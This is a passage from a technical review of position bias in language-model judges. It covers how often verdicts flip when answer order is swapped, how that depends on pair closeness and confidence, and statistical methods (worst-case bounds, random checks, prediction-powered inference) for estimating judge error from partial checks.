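The same judge flips on more than half of the pairs in the top row and on fewer than 5% in the bottom row. A judge that always gives the more probable letter would show a larger difference, because it flips only when the content preference is below 0.8.

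So the same judge could do well in the test by Lukassen and colleagues and badly in Mazur's. Closeness may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also used different models, prompts and settings. Studies in which the same judge saw more than one set of pairs help show how much closeness matters.

### One judge, two sets of pairs

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers for the same judges on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. Many RewardBench pairs test ordinary preferences, such as which chat reply is better, while JudgeBench pairs test which answer is correct in mathematics, coding, reasoning and expert knowledge. The judges returned a verdict and a probability but no explanation. Jev, in the third row, is a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe.

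| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench | Flips, RewardBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 1.3% | 93.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 4.6% | 90.9% | 5.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 92.5% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 4.4% | 76.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 8.7% | 64.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 8.3% | 66.9% | 34.7% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on both sets and flipped about equally often on both. The other four were much less accurate on JudgeBench than on the other set, and flipped three to six times as often. So whether a pair is close or clear depends on the judge. For example, a judge that can solve a mathematics problem may easily tell apart two answers that look equally plausible to a judge that can't.

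The flip rate depends on more than the difficulty of the pairs. Jev and Gemini 3 Flash had similar accuracy on JudgeBench, but Gemini 3 Flash flipped its verdict more than twice as often.

GPT-5.4 flipped on about 5% of the pairs in the table, compared with 66% of the lightly edited stories in Mazur's benchmark. When Li, Miao and colleagues repeated requests without a swap, it changed 5 of 96 verdicts, which is also about 5%, so its flips on those pairs may be mostly chance. That sample is small, though, and a third of the repeated requests were for a factuality judgment on a single answer, not a comparison of two. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort in this study and at high effort in Mazur's, so a lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain the 66%.

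In earlier work with 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts, Shi and colleagues also found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, and only weakly on the length of the prompt and its parts. Question answering shows a similar pattern: the order of two options hardly affects a language model's choice when the right one is clear, but affects it much more when the model is uncertain.

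Whether flips on close pairs do damage depends on how the verdicts are used. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs contribute little to a ranking of systems. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that flips may harm a ranking less than one would expect from their number, but that every flip matters when individual verdicts are used to filter data or as rewards in training. The arguments about rankings are weakest when a researcher compares two versions of the same model, which is a common experiment, because most pairs may be close and an order effect could easily be larger than the improvement.

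### Flips and the judge's confidence

The probability a judge gives its choice can show which pairs are close for it. Li, Miao and colleagues grouped Jev's verdicts by this probability in the original order. When the order was swapped, the verdict flipped on 46% of the pairs with a probability below 0.6. The rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three bands, and only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.9 or above flipped. Random variation between requests explains little of this, since Jev changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests.

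Lukassen and colleagues found a similar decline in eight typed decision models. These models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability. These figures combine flips from the order swap with flips from most of the study's other tests, such as added citations and claimed majorities, so they don't measure the order effect alone.

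Across the same tests, verdicts flipped most often on pairs of one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-4-Turbo answer, two closely related models' work. They flipped least often when tested code was paired with code by open models. The difference in length between the answers had no measurable effect.

Some judges flip even when they report high confidence. In the study by Li, Miao and colleagues, all 23 of GPT-6's flips came at a stated probability below 0.9, but 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips, 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's came at 0.9 or above. These judges write their probability as part of the reply, and such estimates are often overconfident. A researcher who swaps only the low-confidence pairs to save calls would find almost all of Jev's flips but miss most of Qwen3.5's.

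Different judges tend to flip on the same pairs, though only to some extent. When a typed decision model and a 2026 language-model judge see the same pair in both orders, one flips 23% of the time if the other flips, compared with 12% if the other keeps its verdict. The size and direction of the shift are less predictable. Among the typed decision models, the shifts in probability had an average correlation of only 0.17 between two models, so many judges may be vulnerable on the same close pair but favor different positions.

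### Why a flip isn't always a harmless tie-break

If flips happen mostly on close pairs, they arguably don't matter, because a judge with no preference still has to choose, and picking the first answer is no worse than picking at random.

*Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested this idea on language models choosing between CVs and between colours. It sorts preferences into three classes. A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option in either order. The model is indifferent if it has no preference once order is balanced out. A preference is fragile if the model prefers one option but the order can overturn that preference.

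In the log-odds formula, an indifferent judge has a content preference of zero. A fragile preference is nonzero but smaller than the order effect. When the order overturns it, the verdict is a mistake by the judge's own standard. *Fragile Preferences* found cases where the order led a model to choose a strictly worse option, so not every flip is a tie-break.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities is another way to test the tie-break argument. Averaging cannot change a verdict that both orders agree on, so any gain in accuracy must come from the flipped pairs. If the judge were indifferent on all of those pairs, the average would be right on about half of them, no better than a single verdict in random order.

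In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, averaging over the two orders raised Jev's accuracy on 1,850 pairs from 89.9% to 90.7%, a gain of 14 correct verdicts. Jev's verdict flipped with the order on 95 pairs. A single verdict in random order should be right on about half of those, and the 14 extra correct verdicts bring the averaged verdict to roughly 65%. Lukassen and colleagues report a gain of 3.8 points for the small model Tev1, which flipped on about a quarter of the pairs. By the same calculation, its averaged verdict was also right on about 65% of the flipped pairs.

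Both estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Jev's gain starts at zero, and changes for the other seven typed decision models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues ranged from −0.2 to +2.4 points, with intervals that include zero. Still, the gains suggest that judges have a usable preference on at least some flipped pairs, as the idea of fragile preferences predicts.

The direction of the order effect can also change with the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, models favoured the first option when all options were good, and later options when quality was lower. A researcher who measures a preference for the first option on strong models' answers, then subtracts it from verdicts on weak models' answers, could make the bias worse.

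### Verdicts with and without text

All eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias by the paper's definition, even though every prompt told them to ignore the order of the answers. The table shows how often swapping the answers changed each model's verdict, how far that exceeded the rate of change when the same request was repeated, and which slot the model favoured. The first column of numbers is for requests that present the question and both answers as one block of text, and the last is for requests that put the same text into separate fields.

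| Model | Changed after the swap, one block | Excess, one block | Slot favoured, one block | Changed after the swap, separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 10% | 8 | Second | 10% |
| Perplexity Decider | 8% | 8 | Neither | 7% |
| D1 | 13% | 12 | First | 11% |
| Clef | 14% | 14 | Second | 18% |
| Solar Decide | 24% | 15 | First | 25% |
| Kev 4B | 19% | 19 | Second | 24% |
| Clef Flash | 19% | 19 | Second | 27% |
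| Tev1 4B | 24% | 24 | Second | 29% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts, while repeating the comparison in the same order changed almost none. Overall, answers won the same share of verdicts in second place as in first, because the judge favored the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and these effects canceled out.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the language-model judges. The swap changed about the same share of verdicts for Clef (13.9%) and Qwen (14.8%). Qwen's excess was lower, at 6 compared with Clef's 14, because Qwen also changed 9% of its verdicts on repetition. Its lower excess therefore isn't good evidence that judges need to write an explanation to resist the order effect.

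The excess understates the order effect for a noisy judge, but correcting for this still leaves a gap between Qwen and Clef. If chance and order act independently, the share of verdicts that the order changes is the excess divided by twice the consistency minus one. For Qwen this gives 0.06/(2 × 0.91 − 1), or about 7%, compared with 8% for Perplexity Decider and about twice Qwen's share for Clef. Both of those models are built on Qwen, but only Clef seems to have gained an order effect beyond Qwen's.

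Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't identify the cause. It could be the training for decisions, the typed request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read from the model. Running Qwen3.8-27B with an instruction to reply immediately with a letter would separate the missing explanation from the other three.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* offers a partial answer, because its language-model judges also gave no explanation. Jev didn't stand out in this comparison, with the fifth-lowest flip rate of sixteen judges on RewardBench and the sixth-lowest on JudgeBench. However, many of the other judges could reason internally before replying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning either.

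The order effect also varies widely among the typed decision models. Subramanian (2026) tested 14 of them on JudgeBench in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. The strongest models changed 7.7% to 12.9% of their verdicts after the swap, while Kev-4B changed 38.6%. Kev-4B was the least accurate of the 14, at 66.6%, which again suggests that order matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning before the verdict often concentrated nearly all of the probability on one verdict, which often made the judges less accurate. Once a judge has written that answer A is better, the letter A is almost certain to follow, however close the pair was. Counts from repeated runs are therefore a better guide to which pairs are likely to flip than the judge's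 final probability.

### Judge, prompt and pairs together

These results show that no single number can describe how biased a judge is towards a slot. GPT-5.4 flipped on 5% of pairs in one study and 66% in another. Kev-4B flipped on 19% of the training-data pairs and 39% of the JudgeBench pairs, though the two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. Figures from separate studies also can't be used to rank judges. The average judge in PRIMEAPE changed 35% of its verdicts, and Norman and colleagues' Qwen 3 8B changed 19%, but the two studies used different questions.

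The format of the request can change the order effect even when the wording stays the same. Moving the text from one block into separate fields raised Clef Flash's flip rate from 19% to 27%. Solar Decide's flip rate hardly changed, but its average lean toward the first answer disappeared. Moving an answer to second place lowered its probability by an average of 0.12 with one block of text and zero with separate fields.

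The size of an order effect therefore depends on the judge, the prompt and the set of pairs. To measure it in an evaluation, a researcher should run the swap on a random sample of that evaluation's pairs, using the same judge and prompt. A published flip rate for the same judge can't replace this test, especially if the published pairs were easy to tell apart and the new ones are not. Reporting the flip rate separately for close and clear pairs also helps, because a low overall rate may only mean that few pairs were close.

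## What a check on part of the data can show

A researcher who plans ahead can run the swap on a random sample of pairs. Often, though, the verdicts already exist and only some can be checked. For example, an evaluation of 1,000 pairs may have swapped verdicts for 250 and known right answers for 40. Each check measures the judge only on the pairs it covers, and whether the result holds for the rest depends on how the two groups differ.

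### What makes a verdict checkable

Each check needs some of these conditions, and each condition tends to leave out a particular kind of pair:

| Condition | Check that needs it | Pairs it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge saw the pair in both orders | Flips | Pairs that nobody thought worth a second call |
| Both replies are valid | Flips | Pairs on which the judge ignored the required format |
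| Both replies name a winner | Flips, if ties don't count | Close pairs |
| A right answer or a human label exists | Accuracy | Open-ended questions, such as requests for advice |
| The log records which answer carried which letter | Flips and accuracy | Runs of software that saved only the letter |

If the pairs to swap were chosen at random, leaving the others unswapped does not bias the estimated flip rate. But a researcher may have swapped only the pairs on which the judge was unsure, to save model calls. Order effects are larger on these close pairs, so their flip rate would overstate the rate for the whole evaluation.

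Studies treat invalid replies differently. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, drops invalid replies from its correctness judge before calculating accuracy. Mikhailov and colleagues count them as errors. The share of valid verdicts in PRIMEAPE ranged from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so dropping invalid replies would have removed more than a third of Phi-4-mini's and none of Gemini's. Usami and colleagues are stricter and give a judge no result if more than 1% of its replies are invalid. In their study, 34% of Devstral's replies were invalid.

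Some invalid replies contain a clear verdict, so the invalid replies are worth reading. For *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions at several stages of training. After safety training, the model sometimes answered in prose, and the program that extracted its choice missed any letter attached directly to a Korean word. Of the 416 replies that the program excluded, 146 named a letter. The program also accepted invalid replies, such as "AB" or a lone full stop, as choices of the first option. Han corrected this error but couldn't count the affected replies, because the logs contained the full text of only the excluded ones.

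If the judge gives an invalid reply in one order, its valid reply in the other order must be dropped too. Suppose X is clearly better and only the prompt with X first gets a valid reply. Keeping that reply adds a pick for the first slot without the matching pick for the second, and many such pairs would look like position bias. Han applied the same rule to three-option questions, each shown in three arrangements. All three replies were valid for 1,402 of 1,506 questions, and Han dropped the other 104.

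Even when people have judged every pair, they can pick a winner in only a few. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called a tie in 13.8% of judgments of overall quality, 72.4% of judgments of truthfulness and 94.6% of judgments of safety. A researcher who needs a human winner could use most of the pairs to check verdicts on overall quality, but only about one in twenty to check verdicts on safety.

### When the letters line up with the content

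A known answer is less useful if the better answer nearly always carries the same letter. Suppose an evaluation has 40 verdicts with a known better answer, and that answer is B in 36 of them. This can easily happen if a new model always comes second and is usually better. The judge's replies are:

| Better answer | Judge replies A | Judge replies B | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 pairs) | 1 | 3 | 25% |
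| B (36 pairs) | 1 | 35 | 97% |
| All 40 pairs | 2 | 38 | 90% |

A judge could reach 90% agreement by always replying "B", because B is better in 36 of the 40 pairs. In those 36, following the content and following the letter give the same reply, so only the other four pairs can reveal this habit.

Four pairs are too few to distinguish a judge that almost always answers "B" from one that usually picks the better answer, because an accuracy of 1 in 4 has a 95% interval from about 1% to 81%. Even four correct verdicts out of four would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 53% on such pairs.

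The single correct "A" is also weak evidence that the judge read the answers. The judge replied "A" twice. If it had picked those two pairs at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the four where A was better would be:

1 − (36/40 × 35/39) = 19%

The researcher can solve this without more known answers by swapping the order of the answers in the 40 pairs and running the judge again. A is now the better answer in 36 of the pairs, so a judge that always picks B would get those 36 wrong. If the judge is no longer available, the researcher can only report the accuracy for each letter separately, with the number of pairs for each.

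Real collections are usually less lopsided. When PRIMEAPE's annotators named a winner, they preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. On those criteria, a judge that always chose A would therefore agree with them 8 to 14 percentage points more often than a coin toss would.

Constant replies did surprisingly well in that benchmark once ties counted too. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common label, which was often a tie, would be right 66.0% of the time. Only one of their twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate, at 68.8%. They therefore rely mainly on macro-F1, which weights the verdicts A, B and tie equally however common each is. On that measure, Gemini scored 49.4 and the constant reply 28.3. Reports of a judge's agreement with known answers should also give the score of the best constant reply.

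### When most verdicts are unchecked

Suppose the judge saw 250 of 1,000 pairs in both orders and flipped on 20 of them. The flip rate for all 1,000 pairs has a part that the researcher has measured and a part that is unknown:

overall rate = 0.25 × rate on checked pairs + 0.75 × rate on unchecked pairs

If the researcher drew the 250 pairs at random, the unchecked pairs should flip about as often as the checked ones. The best estimate is then 8%, with a margin of about 3 points either way. If nobody knows why those 250 pairs got a swap, the rate on the other 750 could be anything from 0% to 100%:

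lowest possible rate = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

highest possible rate = (20 + 750) / 1,000 = 77%

These are called worst-case bounds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) explains them with an example from the economist Charles Manski. A researcher interviews a sample of homeless people and wants to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them. The missing people may all have found homes, or none may have, so the data alone give a range instead of a single number.

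According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used worst-case bounds for incomplete surveys in 1953, then gave them up because the ranges were often too wide to be useful. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal analysis of such problems to a 1989 paper by Manski.

Collecting more data doesn't narrow the worst-case range if the share of pairs checked stays the same. With 10,000 pairs, 2,500 of them checked and 200 flips found, the margin of error for a random sample shrinks from 3 points to 1, but the worst-case range is still 2% to 77%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width of this range is proportional to the share of missing cases. For a flip rate, the width equals the share of pairs left unchecked, here 75 points. Only checking a larger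 share of the pairs, or knowing something about the unchecked ones, narrows the range.

A researcher often does know something. The table shows how different assumptions about the 750 unchecked pairs change the result:

| Assumption about the unchecked pairs | Overall flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 77% |
| They flip at most as often as the checked pairs | 2% to 8% |
| They flip at least as often as the checked pairs | 8% to 77% |
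| They flip between half and twice as often | 5% to 14% |
| Chance decided which pairs to check | 8%, give or take 3 points |

If the researcher swapped the pairs on which the judge was least confident, it is reasonable to assume that the unchecked pairs flip no more often than the checked ones. It is reasonable to assume they flip at least as often if the checked pairs are the ones with an obvious winner. Molinari recommends starting with the range that requires no assumptions and showing how each added assumption changes it, so that readers can see how much of a conclusion comes from the data.

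Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had taken a test, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, combined the test results with assumptions about infections among untested people and the accuracy of the tests. They concluded that the true infection rate might be much higher than the reported one.

The direction of an order effect is even harder to establish from a partial check. Suppose 15 of the 20 flips favoured the first slot and 5 the second, which is a net order effect of 0.04 on the checked pairs. If the other 750 pairs could all be flips favouring the first slot, or all flips favouring the second, the overall effect could be anywhere from −0.74 to 0.76.

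### How many clean cases are enough

The calculation from the test on 102 copies also gives the number of clean cases needed to rule out a given fault rate when a check finds no faults. With 95% confidence, ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. Ruling out 1% takes 299. If the check finds one fault, ruling out 5% takes 93 cases.

Usami and colleagues later tested a new judge on 485 other items and again found no false preferences, which gives an upper bound of 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for the 102 copies. They note that such bounds assume the items are independent and have the same chance of a fault, and that choosing the items before seeing any replies doesn't make those assumptions true.

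### How selection changes published figures

In the first version of Mazur's benchmark of lightly edited stories, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%. But judges could decline to choose, so this figure covers only the 55% of pairs on which MiMo gave a decisive result. Across all pairs, MiMo flipped on 11%, kept its choice on 44% and left 45% unresolved. If it had to choose on the unresolved pairs, its flip rate could be anything from 11% to 56%. The median model flipped on 45% of its own decisive pairs, so MiMo's lead might disappear. Mazur pointed out the low coverage and named ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as the cleanest judges with solid coverage.

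Declining to choose isn't necessarily a fault. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure whether an answer is correct first searches the web and, if it is still unsure, gives no verdict. The method keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high confidence, but only among the verdicts the judge gives. It marks the remaining cases for human review, which the study didn't carry out. The low error rate is useful to someone who will deal with those cases, but it is misleading if taken as the rate for all cases.

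A share can also change because cases leave the denominator, as Han's study shows. The questions came from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social stereotypes. Some questions give too little information to answer, so the right reply is "unknown". Han compared the model's replies to 8,139 such questions before and after safety training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 1,397 | 535 |
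| Answers against the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Stereotyped share of all answers | 86.23% | 93.04% |

After safety training, the model gave 62% fewer stereotyped answers. It switched to "unknown" on 827 of the 1,397 questions it had previously given a stereotyped answer, and switched from "unknown" to a stereotyped answer on only 11. Answers against the stereotype fell even more, by 82%, so stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the answers other than "unknown". That share alone would wrongly suggest that training had made the model more prone to stereotypes.

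A new prompt that encourages ties can have the same effect on a judge's flip rate. Suppose a judge names a winner in both orders on 200 pairs and flips on 40, or 20%. Under the new prompt, 30 of the flipped pairs and 50 of the stable ones become ties. The judge now flips on 10 of 120 pairs, or about 8%. Its flip rate has more than halved, but it has also stopped giving a verdict on 50 pairs where it used to be consistent. Reporting flips, stable verdicts and ties as shares of all 200 pairs shows both changes.

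An average over many kinds of pairs can hide a weak spot even when every verdict has a key. Usami and colleagues also used their 485 items to test how often the judge picked the better answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a tie counted as a miss. The judge passed overall under both sets of instructions, but did badly on one of the six subsets, which tests whether an answer follows precise instructions:

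| Pairs | Verdicts | Right, neutral instructions | Right, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 154 | 91 (59%) | 58 (38%) |
| The other five subsets | 816 | 745 (91%) | 715 (88%) |
| All | 970 | 836 (86%) | 773 (80%) |

The weak subset makes up only 16% of the items, so it lowers the average by a few points. If half of the pairs in a real evaluation were of this kind, the judge's overall accuracy would be about 63% under the strict instructions. The 96 misses may include many ties, so the judge didn't necessarily choose the worse answer that often. The items aren't a random sample of the benchmark, because Usami and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths.

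### From keyed pairs to pairs without a key

Researchers most often want to use judges on pairs without an answer key, but they can measure accuracy only on pairs with one. The best argument for applying results from pairs with a key to pairs without one is that the judge never sees the key. If two pairs are alike in topic, length and closeness, the verdict can't depend on whether a key exists. The prompt format, which accounts for part of the order effect, is also usually the same.

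Pairs with an answer key usually differ from pairs without one. Keys exist mainly for mathematics, code and factual questions, where one answer is right and the other wrong. A judge can often solve such a question itself. It can't do this when it compares two sensible pieces of advice, and those pairs are also more likely to be close in quality.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines this problem for judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. It cites, but does not rerun, an earlier analysis of web agents. In that analysis, one judge recognised 84% of successes when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18% when it was long. For two other judges, the rate fell from 88% to 36% and from 88% to 48%. Length may not be the cause, since longer records may also come from different kinds of tasks.

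A common correction uses the judge's error rates on labelled cases. If s is the share of successes that the judge recognises and t the share of failures, then:

corrected success rate = (judged success rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose that, on labelled cases with short records, the judge recognises 84% of successes (s = 0.84) and 90% of failures (t = 0.90). Another agent produces longer records, on which the judge recognises only 50% of successes and 90% of failures. If this agent succeeds half of the time, the judge will report a success rate of 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 30%. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/0.74 = 27%, which is even further from the true 50%. An agent that produces short records and succeeds 40% of the time would rank above it.

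The correction can work if the researcher measures error rates separately for each kind of case, but this needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated cases into 48 groups by length, task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures per group. Groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the cases of interest with 600 labels, and 80% with 4,800.

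When some cases lack enough labels, worst-case bounds can still give a range for the success rate. In one example, 20% of cases had no usable labels, and the success rate had to lie between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short records to all cases gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

It is easy to partly test whether a pairwise judge's results on keyed pairs carry over to pairs without a key, because the order swap needs no key. A researcher can compare the flip rates on the two sets. If the judge flips on 6% of the keyed pairs and 22% of the others, its accuracy on the keyed pairs almost certainly doesn't apply to the others. Similar flip rates are encouraging but not conclusive, because a preference for long answers doesn't show up as flips.

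A fault found on keyed pairs is a good reason to look for it in other data, but looking there is usually worthwhile even when the keyed pairs show no fault. Usami and colleagues got different results for gpt-oss on programs than on benchmark answers, and they recommend testing a judge on the inputs it will receive in use.

### Drawing and reporting a checked sample

The most reliable remedy is to choose the pairs to check at random, before anyone looks at the verdicts. Some pairs can have a higher chance of being chosen than others, as long as the researcher records those chances. Suppose the judge's verdicts are uncertain on 100 of 1,000 pairs. The researcher checks all of those and a random one in ten of the other 900, and finds 30 flips among the 100 and 2 among the 90. Adding these up gives 32 flips on 190 pairs, or 17%. But each of the 90 pairs represents ten of the 900, so the estimate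 for all 1,000 is 30 + 20 = 50 flips, or 5%.

Ameur and colleagues compared random human checks with the correction based on fixed error rates. In their simulations with four agents, the correction's average error was as high as 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. With random human checks, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent.

They also warn against stopping as soon as the result looks clear. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 cases, they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the series. An interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but it was wider. Fixing the sample size in advance is simpler.

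Within the sample, each answer should appear once under each letter, which the ordinary swap ensures. The report should then account for every pair in the sample. If a researcher draws 300 of 1,000 pairs at random and swaps them all, the counts might be:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 230 |
| First-slot flip | 15 |
| Second-slot flip | 5 |
| Tie in at least one order | 40 |
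| Invalid reply in at least one order | 10 |

These counts imply that the judge named a winner in both orders on 250 of 300 pairs, a coverage of 83%. It flipped on 8% of those, or 6.7% of the whole sample. If all ten pairs with an invalid reply would have flipped, the rate for the sample would be 10%. The worst-case range of 6.7% to 10% is narrow because only ten outcomes are unknown. Because the 300 pairs were chosen at random, the sample's rate also estimates the rate for all 1,000 pairs, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

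### Combining a few labels with all the verdicts

People can label only a small sample of pairs, while the judge can give a verdict on all of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the human labels with the judge's verdicts. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to evaluating AI models.

Suppose people label 100 pairs drawn at random, and the judge gives verdicts on those and on 1,000 others. On the 1,000 pairs, X wins 62% of the judge's verdicts. On the 100 labelled pairs, X wins 60% of the judge's verdicts but only 52% of the human ones, so the judge is 8 points too favourable to X. Subtracting this gives:

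estimate = 62% + (52% − 60%) = 54%

The researcher doesn't need to know what causes the 8 points, which may come from position bias, letter bias or a preference for long answers. But the researcher must use the same prompt and the same rule for ordering the answers on the labelled pairs as on the others.

How much precision this adds depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, with the judge choosing X on 14 of those and people choosing X on 6. The estimate then has a standard error of 4.7 points, hardly better than the 5.0 points from the human labels alone. Boyeau and colleagues therefore give the judge's verdicts a weight λ between 0 and 1:

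estimate = λ × 62% + (52% − λ × 60%)

With λ = 0, the estimate is the human result of 52%, and with λ = 1 it is the 54% above. The best λ here is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 53% with a standard error of 4.1 points. About 150 human labels without a judge would give the same precision. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the best λ is close to zero, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

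The gains on real data are useful but modest. Boyeau and colleagues tested a version of the method for Bradley–Terry scores on 16,000 human votes about 20 language models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Adding the judge's verdicts increased the effective size of the human sample by 20% to 25%, so 200 labels were as good as 240 to 250 without the judge. The method loses its guarantee if the labelled pairs aren't a random sample of the pool, for example if people chose the easiest pairs to label. Boyeau and colleagues offer a modified version for samples that differ from the pool in known ways.

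Cai and colleagues use the judges' verdicts differently, to reduce how many numbers they have to estimate from human votes. Ranking 20 items from human votes alone means estimating 19 differences in score. They first remove each judge's order effect and find the ranking the judges share. If human preferences follow the same pattern, they only have to estimate how strongly, which is one number instead of 19. This helps most when there are few votes. Systematic disagreement between people and judges doesn't shrink as votes accumulate, so the method adjusts the judges' weight according to how well the result predicts human votes left out of the fit.
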